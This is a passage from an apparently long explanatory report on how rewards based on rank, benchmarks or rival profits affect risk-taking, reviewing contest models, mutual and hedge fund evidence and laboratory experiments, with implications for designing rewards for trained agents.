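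If all contestants double their spread, each is back to a 10% chance of winning and the results are twice as noisy, which makes the ranking a worse guide to ability. An agent that is 5 points better than its rival wins 76% of the time if both have a standard deviation of 5, but only 57% of the time if both have one of 20. Training on such a ranking would reinforce luck more often, and the top-ranked agent would be less likely to be the best one.

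The evenly spaced rank reward from the first section, (n − k)/(n − 1), affects the choice of risk less than a single prize does. Under it, an agent's expected reward is its average chance of beating each rival. An agent with one rival 10 points ahead and another 10 behind is indifferent to the spread of its outcomes, because a wider spread raises its chance of beating the first rival as much as it lowers its chance of beating the second. Risk still helps agents near the bottom and hurts those near the top.

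Current position matters in the same way when a contest has several rounds. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, find that a contestant should maximise the variability of its performance in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one. A position is weak if the contestant has low expected performance, a heavy handicap or poor results so far. In positions between weak and strong, moderate variability is sometimes best.

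### Gambling away an equal start

Contestants can accept a bad bet even when they aren't behind. Seel and Strack (2012), in an earlier paper also called *Gambling in Contests*, studied players who start with equal wealth. Each player's wealth then moves up and down at random, usually with a downward trend. Players see only their own wealth and can stop at any time, but must stop if they reach zero. The one who stops with the most wealth wins the only prize. Online casinos run similar tournaments, in which players pay a fixed entry fee and the one with the most chips at the end wins.

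If gambling loses money on average, the players would keep the most money by all stopping immediately. But if all the others stopped, one player could keep gambling until it was slightly ahead, which would almost always happen before it went broke, and so win nearly every time. As a result, they all gamble.

Players can take extreme risks. If ten players start with 100 each and the gamble is fair, Seel and Strack's equilibrium formula implies that half of them finish with less than 2 and about 7% finish with more than 500, which keeps the average at 100.

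Players lose the most when the gamble is only slightly unfavourable. Suppose two players start with 100 each, and their wealth varies with a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time. By the same formula, they lose 8.6 each on average if the trend is −0.01 per unit of time, but only 1.5 if it is −0.1, because they stop much sooner when the odds are worse. A designer who checks only whether agents refuse terrible bets could therefore miss the larger losses from slightly unfavourable ones.

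Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, tested this in a laboratory. Each participant watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, with a downward trend. They could stop it at any time within 90 seconds, and the higher of two stopped numbers won the prize. Participants took losing gambles and lost the most when the trend was moderately negative, as the theory predicts. But the pattern was similar when the same people faced the same gamble without a rival, where anyone maximising expected utility should have stopped at once. Competition did seem to add some risk-taking at the moderate trend, but because much of the gambling also occurred without it, the experiment gives only limited support to the explanation that rewards for rank cause the pattern.

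### Leaders who gamble

Chen and colleagues prove that when there are two contestants and a limit on how much risk each can take, the leader should always play safe and the laggard should take as much risk as it can. With a third contestant, this no longer always holds.

For example, a leader might be 2 points ahead of two tied rivals, each of whose remaining results has a standard deviation of 10. If the leader takes no risk, it wins only when both rivals fail to gain 2 points, or 34% of the time. If it takes as much risk as they do, it wins 39% of the time. With a lead of 10 points, taking no risk is better, at 71% against 63%. The two strategies are equally good at a lead of just over 5 points. With more rivals, the leader needs a bigger lead before it should avoid risk, because at least one rival is more likely to catch up. Chen and colleagues also find that with three or more contestants,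 everyone takes maximum risk at the start. An early lead is worth the risk because only the leader can benefit from locking it in.

*Tournaments in Mutual Fund Families* (Kempf and Ruenzi, 2004) describes a 2003 model by Taylor in which leaders have a different reason to gamble. If fund managers take each other's reactions into account, midyear winners should raise their risk more than losers do, because they anticipate the losers' gamble. If managers ignore those reactions, the losers should raise their risk more.

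In a simplified version, two funds each hold either stocks or cash. If both hold the same thing, the gap doesn't change and the leader wins. Suppose the laggard would overtake the leader 40% of the time if it held stocks and the leader held cash, but only 20% of the time if the positions were reversed, because stocks usually rise. The leader wants to match the laggard and the laggard wants to differ, so each has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the leader holds stocks two-thirds of the time and the laggard only one-third. The leader holds the riskier asset more often because it is more likely to be overtaken when only the laggard holds stocks than when only the laggard holds cash.

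Which managers gamble depends on whether they face an opponent who reacts. Hallahan and Faff, in *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds*, summarise Taylor's prediction that managers who are behind gamble when the benchmark is set from outside, while managers who are ahead gamble when the benchmark is their competitors' performance. Kempf and Ruenzi argue that funds take account of each other only when they have few competitors, and their fund data fit this.

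Leaders can also gamble when they have so many competitors that no single one matters. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) models a very large number of managers who choose between a stock and a riskless bond and can't bet against either. Each manager attracts new money according to the gap between their result and the industry average, and the inflow rises faster the further ahead they get. This reward depends on performance against a benchmark, with a bonus for extreme success, rather than purely on rank. It gives risk-neutral managers a reason to be as different from the average as possible.

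Suppose the average manager has 100, with 50 of it in the stock. A manager with 110 would have 60 more in the stock than average by buying only the stock, and 50 less by buying only the bond, so the stock makes its result differ more from the average. A manager with 90 would have 40 more or 50 less, so it chooses the bond. Because both are trying to differ from the average, the interim leaders hold volatile portfolios and the laggards hold safe ones. Someone who looked only at how much each manager's profit varied would wrongly conclude that the laggards had stopped gambling. The effect largely disappears when managers are so risk-averse that the bonus hardly tempts them.

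Who takes more risk depends on the kinds of risk available as well as the number of competitors. In Chen and colleagues' model, an extra rival makes the leader more willing to take risks, while Kempf and Ruenzi expect leaders to take more risk than laggards when rivals are few. The models differ in the risks available. A leader can neutralise a rival's bet on a shared asset by making the same bet, but it can't copy luck specific to the rival. A designer therefore needs to know which assets and actions the agents share.

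### An investor who loses at most half the time

Rewarding investors for rank doesn't always lead them to invest badly. Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, consider two investors who start with one dollar each and want to finish with more than the other. The growth-optimal portfolio is the one that maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth. An investor who makes one fair gamble at the start and then holds this portfolio will finish behind the opponent no more than half the time, whatever the opponent does.

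The initial gamble is necessary because an opponent could otherwise hold the same growth-optimal portfolio as the investor and add a fair bet that multiplies wealth by 1.01 with a probability of 99% and by 0.01 with a probability of 1%. The opponent would then win 99% of the time. To prevent this, the investor first exchanges their dollar for a random amount U, with every value between 0 and 2 equally likely.

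Let V be the opponent's final wealth divided by what one dollar in the growth-optimal portfolio would have become. The opponent finishes ahead only if V is greater than U, and for any given V the chance of that is at most V/2. Bell and Cover show that V averages at most 1 for any portfolio and any fair gamble, so the opponent's overall chance of finishing ahead is at most one-half.

The best strategy therefore combines a sound investment with a gamble that produces nothing. Seel and Strack's players make the same gamble when there are two of them and the odds are fair, since their final wealth is also spread evenly between zero and twice the starting amount. The gamble loses no money on average if fair odds are available, but if every available gamble loses money on average, as in the casino tournaments, the contest leads players to waste wealth.

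When investors start with unequal wealth, the one behind again has reason to take large risks. If one has 50 and the other 100, the poorer investor should in effect stake everything on an even chance of doubling its money. Half the time it is ruined, and half the time it draws level and then has an even chance of winning, so it wins a quarter of all contests.

Rewarding market share does not encourage the same gambles as rewarding rank. Bell and Cover's theorem also applies to an investor rewarded for its fraction of the two players' combined wealth. If the investor holds the growth-optimal portfolio, this fraction is 1/(1 + V), where V is the opponent's wealth divided by the investor's. For a given average V, variation in V raises the average fraction, so fair gambles by the opponent only help the investor. An opponent making the bet that won 99% of contests would have an expected share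 of 49.8%. Two equal agents rewarded for share therefore do not need the initial gamble, because the growth-optimal portfolio alone guarantees each an expected share of at least half.

### What a designer can check

The prize fraction is the easiest condition to check, because it is part of the reward formula. A designer who wants to keep rewarding rank but discourage gambling can reward the top half of the field or space the rewards evenly. Either choice removes the incentive to gamble for a typical contestant, but not for one far behind.

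The importance of a gap depends on its ratio to the standard deviation of the results still to come, so a lead of $10 can be safe in a quiet market but offer almost no protection in a volatile one. Gaps also grow if agents carry their wealth from one scoring period to the next, and a laggard may then start every period so far behind that only a large gamble can help. Restarting each period from equal wealth prevents this.

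A given gap matters more when less time remains. If results are independent from week to week, a standard deviation of 20 points in the change in the gap over four weeks becomes 10 over one week. The chance that a laggard 10 points behind will catch up then falls from 31% to 16% unless it takes bigger risks, while the leader can play safe with a smaller lead. A test that stops well before the scoring date could miss the riskiest behaviour.

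Risk-taking also depends on who can see the standings. An agent that can't see its rivals' holdings can't copy them, and if it can't see its rank, it can respond to it only by guessing from its own results. Some casinos publish their leaderboards with a delay, and Seel and Strack point out that players should then wait until near the end to gamble, so that nobody sees their results in time. But hiding the standings doesn't remove the incentive to gamble. The players in Seel and Strack's model gamble without seeing each other at all, and a contestant who needs to finish in the top tenth of a large field gains from a wider spread of possible results even if it never learns its place.

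## What fund managers and experimental traders did when ranked

Most of the field evidence on these predictions comes from mutual funds. A mutual fund pools money from many investors, and its manager decides what to buy with it. Newspapers and data firms rank funds with similar aims, most prominently for the calendar year. The way investors react to these rankings makes the competition resemble a tournament, though nobody designed it as one.

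### Where investors send their money

Fund companies mostly earn a percentage of the money they manage, so their income grows when new investors arrive as well as when their investments do well. In the mid-1990s the usual fee was between 0.25% and 0.60%, according to *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a strategy+business article by the economists Keith Brown and Laura Starks.

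Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, measured how these arrivals depend on rank, using 690 US equity funds from 1971 to 1990. They defined a fund's flow over a year as

flow = (A₁ − A₀ × (1 + R)) / A₀,

where A₀ and A₁ are the fund's assets at the start and end of the year and R is its return. A fund that starts with $100 million, earns 10% and ends with $121 million has a flow of 11%. Sirri and Tufano ranked each fund among those with the same objective, then estimated how steeply the next year's flow rose with rank in each fifth of the ranking. In the top fifth, a climb of five percentiles went with an extra inflow of 8.4%. Anywhere lower, the same climb went with at most 1.4%. In the bottom fifth, rank made practically no difference, so the very worst funds suffered no special penalty.

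This pattern rewards only some gambles. Suppose a fund at the 80th percentile takes a bet that is equally likely to move it up or down by five percentiles. By Sirri and Tufano's estimates, winning raises its inflow by about 8.4% of its assets and losing lowers it by about 0.3%, so the bet brings in about 4% on average. A fund in the middle of the ranking gains nothing from the same bet, because losing lowers its inflow as much as winning raises it. A fund at the 10th percentile also gains nothing, and would need a bet large enough to carry it most of the way up the ranking. Investors also seemed to dislike volatility a little. The standard deviation of a fund's monthly returns averaged 5%, and flows fell by about 1% for each extra percentage point.

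Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated a similar curve for growth funds and growth-and-income funds between 1982 and 1992. They used it to work out which funds, given their returns so far that year, stood to gain from more risk and which from less. They then compared each fund's shareholdings in September and December, and found that funds changed the riskiness of their holdings in the direction they stood to gain from. This is good evidence of intent, because a fund's holdings change when its manager trades, whereas its volatility can also change because the market does.

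Economists still disagree about the lower half of the curve. Spiegel and Zhang argued in 2013 that the whole relation between performance and flows is a straight line when properly estimated, which would remove the incentive to gamble for new money. Yadav and Covachev (2017), in *On the relation between flows and performance in the mutual fund industry*, used Spiegel and Zhang's measure, the change in a fund's market share, and still found a curve. They also separated purchases from withdrawals. Purchases rise steeply near the top, as Sirri and Tufano found, but withdrawals rise steeply near the bottom. When a fund in the lower half gambles, failure therefore drives away more money than success attracts, unless the gamble is big enough to lift the fund to the top.

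*Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (2010) reports that flows became less sensitive to high performance after 2000. Before 2000, but not afterwards, low-performing funds raised their risk towards the end of the year, as one would expect if managers had been chasing the inflow. Top funds still attract new money, though. In data from 1999 to 2022, Chen and colleagues found that the top 5% of funds grew by nearly 12% over the following year from new money alone.

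### The study that started the argument

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, asked whether managers who were behind at mid-year took more risk for the rest of the year. They used data on 334 growth-oriented US funds from 1976 to 1991. Brown and Starks's later article describes twelve annual tournaments, from 1980 to 1991.

For each fund and year, the researchers calculated the total return from January to a date in July, when managers would have seen the second-quarter rankings. They classed funds above the median as interim winners and those below it as interim losers. They then divided the standard deviation of each fund's monthly returns after that date by the standard deviation before it, and split the funds again at the median of this ratio. The two splits put each fund in one of four groups. If standing had no connection with risk, each group would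 hold about a quarter of the funds.

Instead, losers with a high ratio and winners with a low one were more common than expected. Chen and colleagues note in an early draft of their paper that both groups raised their risk late in the year, but the losers raised it more. Jans and Otten (2005) report in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* that the effect appeared only in the second half of the American sample, from 1986 to 1991. Brown and Starks connect this timing to the financial press, which paid more attention to relative performance from the mid-1980s.

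They also describe a typical bonus, which is 100% of base salary for a manager who finishes in the top quarter, 50% for one in the next quarter, and nothing for one below the median. A manager heading for just below the median can gain half a year's salary by climbing a little, and loses no bonus by finishing last.

The grid shows how often losers raised their risk more than winners did, but not by how much, because it records only which side of a median each fund fell on. The ratio behind it is also very noisy, because with a cut-off at the end of July, the later standard deviation comes from five monthly returns. An estimate from five independent draws of a normal variable is typically off by about a third.

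### Disputes over measurement

Using daily returns reduces the typical error to about 7%, because August to December has about 105 trading days. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) examined 230 US funds from 1985 to 1995 and reproduced the pattern that Brown and colleagues had found with monthly returns, but not with daily returns for the same funds.

Busse traced the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's. When good days follow good days, their returns add up over a month instead of cancelling out. For example, a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring days, with none between days further apart, makes the standard deviation of monthly returns about 17% higher than it would be with no correlation. If the correlation vanished in the second half of the year, risk measured from monthly returns would fall by 15% even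 though the size of the daily swings hadn't changed. If the correlation changed differently for winners and losers, it could look as if their managers had behaved differently.

Goriaev, Nijman and Werker then reached the opposite view about which data to trust. By Jans and Otten's account, they found that autocorrelation affects tests on monthly data less than tests on daily data. They also questioned the assumption that funds' returns are independent. Suppose that most of one year's losers hold shares in small companies, and such shares become volatile in the autumn. Dozens of funds then fall in the loser-with-high-ratio cell because of a single event, and a test that counts each fund as separate evidence greatly overstates the strength of the result. Goriaev and co-authors concluded that related returns don't necessarily invalidate the test if the parts of the returns specific to each fund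 are unrelated.

Schwarz raised a different problem in 2012, known as sorting bias. A fund's volatility tends to return to normal after a period when it was unusually high or low. Suppose two funds normally have a volatility of 15%, but in the first half of the year one happened to have 20% and the other 10%. If both return to 15%, the ratio of second-half to first-half volatility is 0.75 for the first fund and 1.5 for the second, although neither manager tried to change the fund's risk. In a rising market the riskier fund is more likely to be ahead at mid-year, so winners will seem to cut risk and losers to increase it. In a falling market the riskier fund is more likely to be behind, and the pattern reverses.

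Researchers have since tried to measure what managers intended. Schwarz used the shares that funds reported holding, as did Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele in 2009. But Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out in *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences* that funds may publish their holdings only quarterly or half-yearly, so a manager could take a risk and unwind it between reports.

Tests on other markets have given mixed results. Melton, Zorn and DeFusco, in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found no sign of the behaviour among global and international equity funds. Jans and Otten repeated the American test with monthly returns for 422 UK funds from 1989 to 2003. Over the whole period, they found a significant difference for only one of five possible cut-off months, and in that case winners had raised their risk more. Removing the funds that had closed made no difference. But when they split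 the period, they found that losers raised risk more in 1989–1996 and winners raised it more in 1997–2003, each for four of the five months.

They suggest that managers had read the 1996 study, and that leaders who knew laggards gamble raised their own risk to stay ahead, as in Taylor's model from the previous section. The timing is consistent with this, but the later period also includes the boom and crash in technology shares. Those market changes could have produced the same reversal, either through sorting bias or by making laggards fear for their jobs.

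### Small families and falling markets

Many funds belong to a family, a group run by one company that decides which managers to promote and which funds to advertise. Managers therefore compete within the family as well as against outsiders with the same investment style. Kempf and Ruenzi found that in large families, managers who were behind partway through the ranking period raised their risk more than those who were ahead. They found the reverse in small families. They tried cutoffs between small and large families ranging from 16 to 36 funds.

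UK fund families are much smaller. In Zhang, Ding and colleagues' sample from 2001 to 2010, the average family had 4 funds and the largest had 11. Funds that led their family at mid-year raised their risk more than those that trailed, as in small American families. When the researchers ranked funds against all others with the same investment style, the laggards raised their risk more. A manager can be ahead in one ranking and behind in the other, so researchers who examine only one may attribute the manager's response to the wrong contest.

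Fear of dismissal can make managers who are behind take less risk, the reverse of the usual prediction. Managers lose their jobs over poor results, and the risk of dismissal is higher when markets fall. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that whether managers who were behind took more or less risk than those who were ahead depended on this danger, and that in bad times they took less. Zhang, Ding and colleagues found the same within UK fund families when markets were falling. Sorting bias would create a similar pattern in volatility, but it has less influence on a measure built from holdings, so the 2009 study is more convincing on this point.

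The possibility of dismissal also changes the reward, because a manager who falls below some rank loses a salary as well as a bonus. The reward then has two steps, one at the top of the ranking and one near the bottom, and a manager just above the lower step has a reason to be careful.

### Funds with a large lead

Chen and colleagues ran the largest recent test. Their model predicts that only the leader changes its behaviour, and only when its lead is big enough. They used daily returns for US equity funds from 1999 to 2022, a total of 58,419 fund-year observations. They divided the funds into twelve styles, which gave 288 annual contests. In each contest, they classed the top fifth of funds at the end of June as leaders and the bottom fifth as trailers, then measured the change in annualised volatility from the first half of the year to the second.

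Leaders cut their volatility by 0.421 percentage points more than the middle group did, which agrees with the theory, but trailers also cut theirs by 0.337 points more. Leaders and trailers therefore differed by less than 0.1 points, when the average fund's volatility was 20%. A gap that small would be hard to detect with Brown and colleagues' comparison of losers with winners, which also can't show whether one group added risk or the other reduced it.

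The size of a fund's lead matters more than being in the leading group. Each extra percentage point by which a leader was ahead of the fund at the 80th percentile was associated with a further cut of 0.63 points in volatility. Chen and colleagues give the example of a 10-point lead, which implies a cut of 6.3 points, but few funds get that far ahead by June. The median leader was ahead by 1.5 points and a fund at the 95th percentile by 3.35, so their implied cuts differ by about 1.1 points.

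The cuts also came from a small part of the leading group. Funds between the 80th and 90th percentiles hardly changed their risk at any time of year. The top 5% cut volatility by 1.9 points more than the middle group when the comparison started in July, and by 2.3 points more when it started in December.

Some of this could be sorting bias. Volatile funds tend to land at both ends of a ranking, because extreme results usually come from large bets, and their volatility would probably have fallen anyway. This would explain why trailers also reduced their risk. Chen and colleagues' model doesn't predict that reduction, and they tentatively attribute it to managers' fear for their careers. Two details favour a deliberate choice by the leaders. Distance from the cut-off mattered much more for leaders than for trailers, and as December approached, the leaders' cuts grew while the trailers' cuts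 shrank until they were undetectable. If volatility were only returning to normal, there would be no obvious reason for the two groups to differ in these ways.

### Hedge funds

Hedge funds serve wealthy investors and institutions, can borrow heavily, and usually pay their managers a share of the gains. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Gadgil and Andrews, 2024), a study from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, uses confidential filings from between 2013 and 2022. They provide 10,274 observations, each covering one fund for one year. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on commercial databases, where reporting is voluntary and funds sometimes hide or smooth their bad months.

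A fund at the bottom of the mid-year ranking raised the standard deviation of its monthly returns by 0.2 percentage points more than a fund at the top. This is a modest rise, about a twentieth of the 4% average. The estimate allows for volatility drifting back to normal and for changes in autocorrelation, the two problems in the earlier mutual-fund studies.

Both the best fifth and the worst fifth of funds raised their risk relative to funds in the middle, a U-shaped pattern that a simple comparison of bottom with top misses. The worst fifth raised it more. An earlier study of hedge funds, published in 2001 and based on a commercial database, had found that leaders cut their risk and laggards changed little. Gadgil and Andrews suggest that the difference may come from the funds covered, selective reporting or changes in the industry.

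Laggards and leaders took different kinds of risk. Laggards increased their leverage, the size of their positions relative to their own capital, by 10 percentage points more than their peers. Leaders' returns became less closely tied to an index of the hedge-fund industry, while laggards' returns became more closely tied to it. The leaders behaved much like managers who are ahead in Basak and Makarov's model, who try to differ from the average. They did not follow the advice to protect a lead by copying the competition.

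Investors' power to leave appears to affect how much risk poorly performing funds take. Among the worst fifth, funds whose investors could withdraw everything within a month raised monthly volatility by 0.2 points more than funds whose investors couldn't withdraw anything in that time. Funds that borrowed responded less to poor results than funds that didn't, perhaps because their lenders monitored them.

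A fund's own performance also affected how much risk it took, without any comparison to other funds. Many hedge funds have a high-water mark, so the manager earns no performance fee until the fund has made up its past losses. Funds below that mark in June raised their monthly volatility by 0.1 to 0.2 points more than funds above it. An agent with the same fee rule but no competitors would have the same reason to take more risk.

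### What managers' contracts pay for

The studies so far mostly infer a manager's incentive from how investors behave. *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, by Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, instead uses descriptions of managers' pay from funds' disclosure documents. It matches 3,265 US equity funds with their announced benchmarks and covers 2000 to 2013. According to earlier work it cites, more than 79% of managers have pay that depends on performance against a specified benchmark. The manager usually receives a bonus for beating the benchmark and faces no penalty for missing it.

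A bonus for beating a benchmark is worth max(0, P − B), where P is the fund's return and B is the benchmark's. Extra risk raises the expected bonus most when the two are level. If the final gap, P − B, is normally distributed with mean d and standard deviation s, increasing s raises the expected bonus at a rate proportional to φ(d/s), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. That height is 0.40 when the fund is level with its benchmark, 0.24 when it is one standard deviation ahead or behind, and 0.05 when it is two. A manager slightly ahead of the benchmark should therefore add risk, while a manager who only needs to keep first place should not.

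Lee and colleagues found that funds whose mid-year return was closest to the benchmark raised their risk most, and that the effect was strongest where the contract named a clear benchmark. Managers without performance pay did not respond this way. When the researchers assigned each fund a benchmark at random, the effect disappeared. Once they included the distance from the benchmark, changes in risk were no longer explained by a fund's distance from the median of its peers, the measure that tournament studies had used.

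Managers hadn't received their contracts at random, so other differences between the funds may have affected the results. Lee and colleagues matched funds with and without performance pay on observable characteristics, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out. Two other studies support their findings. Elton and co-authors reported in 2003 that poorly performing funds with incentive fees raised their risk more than poorly performing funds without them. Kaniel and Parham found in 2017 that funds just short of the *Wall Street Journal*'s "Category Kings" list, which names the top performers in each category, started to deviate more from their category, apparently to get onto the list.

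These results weaken the case that rank itself is the cause. Many managers seem to respond to the nearest threshold that affects their pay, which may be an index, a published list or a place in the ranking. A tournament among peers creates such thresholds, but so do other contracts. Lee and colleagues also found an exception among managers with extremely poor results, who raised their risk again, possibly as a last attempt to keep their jobs. This seems to conflict with the evidence that fear of dismissal makes laggards careful, but both can be true if that fear restrains managers only until dismissal looks almost certain.

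Estimates of the cost to investors vary. Lee and colleagues put it at about $26 billion a year for American mutual funds, and Huang, Sialm and Zhang found in 2011 that funds with stable risk outperformed those that changed it a lot. In the UK families, by contrast, interim winners took more risk and then beat the losers on risk-adjusted returns, but did worse on raw returns. Mutual fund managers with their own money in the fund shifted risk less, but among leading hedge funds, a manager's stake was associated with more risk-taking.

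### Experiments that assign the incentive

In a laboratory, experimenters can rank some participants and leave others unranked as a control group, which removes most of the doubts about contracts and volatility. The control group matters because many participants in Embrey and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, took losing gambles even when they had no rival.

Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler (2014), in *Rank matters*, ran eighteen sessions with ten participants each. Everyone started with 15,000 tokens and made twelve investment decisions, each time spreading 100 shares over six lotteries. All the lotteries had an average payoff of zero. One kind had a five-in-six chance of losing 15 tokens per share and a one-in-six chance of gaining 75. A second kind reversed these outcomes, with a likely gain of 15 and an unlikely loss of 75. The third gained or lost 20 with equal chances.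 Each kind came in two versions, one with a single die that decided everyone's result and one with a separate die for each participant.

In one treatment, participants were paid in proportion to their tokens and saw only their own results. In another, they were paid the same way but also saw how they compared with the others. In the third, pay depended entirely on rank, with most of the money going to the top places. People who could see that they were behind preferred lotteries with a rare large gain, and people who could see that they were ahead preferred those with a rare large loss. This pattern was almost identical whether or not rank affected pay, but it didn't appear when participants saw only their own results.

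A leader who put all 100 shares into the lottery with the rare large loss had a five-in-six chance of adding 1,500 tokens to the lead and a one-in-six chance of losing 7,500. This lottery has exactly the same standard deviation as its mirror image, the one with the rare large gain, so a study that measured only volatility would show leaders and laggards taking equal risks. Nearly all the fund studies measure risk by volatility, so they can't detect a leader protecting its position in this way.

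Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they were merely shown a ranking, and also when they were paid by rank. Students reacted only when rank affected their pay. In an earlier version of the paper, based on 204 professionals, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) found that paying for rank added nothing to the effect of an anonymous ranking. They attributed the response to a desire for a positive self-image.

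Investors who are behind don't seem to need publicity to take more risk. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with 864 students and 330 professionals that varied whether the experimenters publicly announced the winners or the losers. The announcement made little difference among the professionals, because those who were behind had already raised their risk for their own reasons.

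It is uncertain how people outside finance respond to a ranking that doesn't affect their pay. Dijk and colleagues' participants responded to one as strongly as to a paid tournament, while Kirchler and colleagues' students ignored it. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. Findings agree better when a bonus depends on the result. In *Winners and losers in investment competition* (2024), participants competing for a bonus raised the risk of their portfolios when they learned their rank was low. They also raised it after falling in the ranking and lowered it after climbing, regardless of their current rank.

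Dijk and colleagues summarise two further experiments on the leader's choice. Nieken and Sliwka had pairs of contestants choose between a safe strategy and a risky one. Leaders mostly played safe when the two contestants' risks were independent, but when the risks were correlated they might copy the laggard's risky choice, as the theory predicts. Linde and Sonnemans, however, found that people took more risk when they were ahead. Their participants were more likely to choose a risky option when another person was due to receive a low payoff than when that person was due to receive a high one. Comparison with somebody else therefore doesn't by itself make people gamble when they are behind, and the structure of the contest also matters.

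Rankings can affect prices as well as portfolios. In laboratory asset markets, participants trade a made-up asset with each other, and a bubble occurs when its price rises well above what the asset will pay out. James and Isaac found in 2000 that bubbles were larger when traders' pay depended on a tournament. Schoenberg and Haruvy later found that bubbles were larger when traders heard about the best performer than when they heard about the worst. A likely reason is that a trader who sells an overpriced asset too early falls behind everyone still holding it. This is only a missed gain if the reward is absolute profit, but a trader rewarded for rank loses position and may do better to keep buying for as long as the others do. If several trained agents reasoned this way, their combined buying could move the price, and testing one agent at a time would not reveal this.

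### How large the effect is, and for whom

The best-supported claim is that investors disproportionately reward the funds at the top of the ranking. Researchers have found this effect in data from the 1970s to the 2020s, although its strength has changed. There is also fairly strong evidence that people adjust how much risk they take when they know their rank. The experiments show this most clearly because they assign the ranking, and the evidence from contracts also supports it.

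Laggards gambled more than leaders in most of the experiments, as originally claimed. Among real funds, they did so only in some periods and markets, and the average effect was small. The table shows estimates by Chen and colleagues for mutual funds and, in the last row, by Gadgil and Andrews for hedge funds.

| Groups compared | Difference in the change in volatility | Relative to average volatility |
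|---|---|---|
| Leading fifth against the middle | −0.42 points, annualised | 2% |
| Trailing fifth against the middle | −0.34 points, annualised | 2% |
| Leading fifth against the trailing fifth | −0.08 points, annualised | 0.4% |
| Top twentieth against the middle | −1.9 to −2.3 points, annualised | about 10% |
| Bottom hedge fund against the top one | +0.2 points, monthly | 5% |

Raising a fund's monthly standard deviation by 0.2 points would do little for a laggard's prospects. Suppose a hedge fund with a monthly standard deviation of 4% is 10 points short of its target with six months left. Its chance of reaching the target is about 15.4%, which would rise to 16.6% with a standard deviation of 4.2% and to 30% with one of 8%. A manager who cared only about reaching the target would increase risk by much more than the average laggard does.

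Real managers have reasons to limit risk. They can lose their jobs, some have their own savings in the fund, lenders may restrict their borrowing, and some investors avoid volatile funds. The results vary with several of these conditions. Mutual-fund managers without performance pay don't change their risk in response to their distance from a benchmark, and hedge-fund managers who are behind change it more when their investors can leave quickly. An agent trained only on its rank has no job or savings to lose, and no lender restricts its borrowing unless the designer puts one in the environment. The small average changes in risk among funds are therefore a poor guide to how much risk such an agent might take.

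## Measuring profit against a benchmark or against rivals

Many fund managers respond more to the benchmark in their contract than to their rank. A reward measured against a benchmark changes with every dollar of difference between profit and the benchmark, so it lacks the sudden jumps that make gambling attractive when the reward depends on rank. The source of the benchmark largely determines whether the reward rises when rivals lose money and how much risk it encourages.

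### Luck that competitors share

Suppose two ice-cream sellers, A and B, work on the same beach. In an average summer, A is careful and makes a profit of 110, while B is careless and makes 100. A hot summer adds 50 to both profits and a cold one subtracts 50, so they make 160 and 150 in a hot summer, and 60 and 50 in a cold one. A's profit mostly reflects the weather, but the difference between A and B is 10 either way.

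Each seller also has some luck of its own, such as a broken freezer. If this luck has a standard deviation of 5, and hot and cold summers are equally likely, A's profit has a standard deviation of about 50. The 10 that A earns by being careful is only a fifth of that. The difference between the sellers has a standard deviation of about 7, so the same 10 stands out much better. For the average gain to reach twice its standard error, an employer would need about 100 summers of A's profits but only two summers of differences. (Many training algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward for the same reason.)

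Subtraction can also add noise, because it brings in B's luck. If the weather changed profits by only 2, the standard deviation would be 5.4 for A's own profit and still 7.1 for the difference. For two agents whose results are equally variable, the difference is less noisy than either result only if their correlation ρ is above one-half. Subtracting only ρ times the rival's profit reduces noise at any positive correlation. Averaging over more peers also reduces noise, because their individual luck mostly cancels out. With ten peers instead of one, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 7.1 to 5.2.

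In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström set out the general principle that pay should depend on whatever carries information about an agent's effort. *Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets* (Ivars, 2026) applies it to two managers at rival firms, each of whom works or shirks and then succeeds or fails. Events that affect both firms may link their results. If the results tend to match, the cheapest way to motivate a manager is to pay for doing better than the rival. If they tend to differ, it is cheapest to pay when both succeed. If they are unrelated, the rival's result is irrelevant to pay.

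Suppose working costs a manager $10 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, and that pay can't be negative. The table shows how much the firm must pay on average in Ivars's model to make working worthwhile when the other manager also works. In the top row, shared events make joint success and joint failure each 10 percentage points more likely than if the managers' results were independent. In the bottom row, each is 10 points less likely.

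| The two managers' results | Pay for own success | Pay only for success when the rival fails | Pay only when both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend to match | $30.00 | $17.50 | $38.30 |
| Are unrelated | $30.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Tend to differ | $30.00 | $42.50 | $21.70 |

In the top row, a manager who works succeeds alone 14% of the time, compared with only 6% for one who shirks. The firm can therefore offer $125 for succeeding alone and still spend less on average than if it paid for every success.

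Ivars assumes that neither manager can help or sabotage the other, and the $17.50 contract looks much less attractive without that assumption. A manager who could make the rival fail every time would collect the $125 in 60% of cases instead of 14%, which would raise the manager's average pay from $17.50 to $75. The manager would therefore gain from sabotage if it cost less than $57.50. If pay depended only on the manager's own success, the manager would gain nothing from sabotage.

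### References that an agent can move

A designer can remove shared luck without paying for sabotage by choosing a reference that the agent can't affect. If b is such a reference, the expected reward is

E[π − b] = E[π] − E[b],

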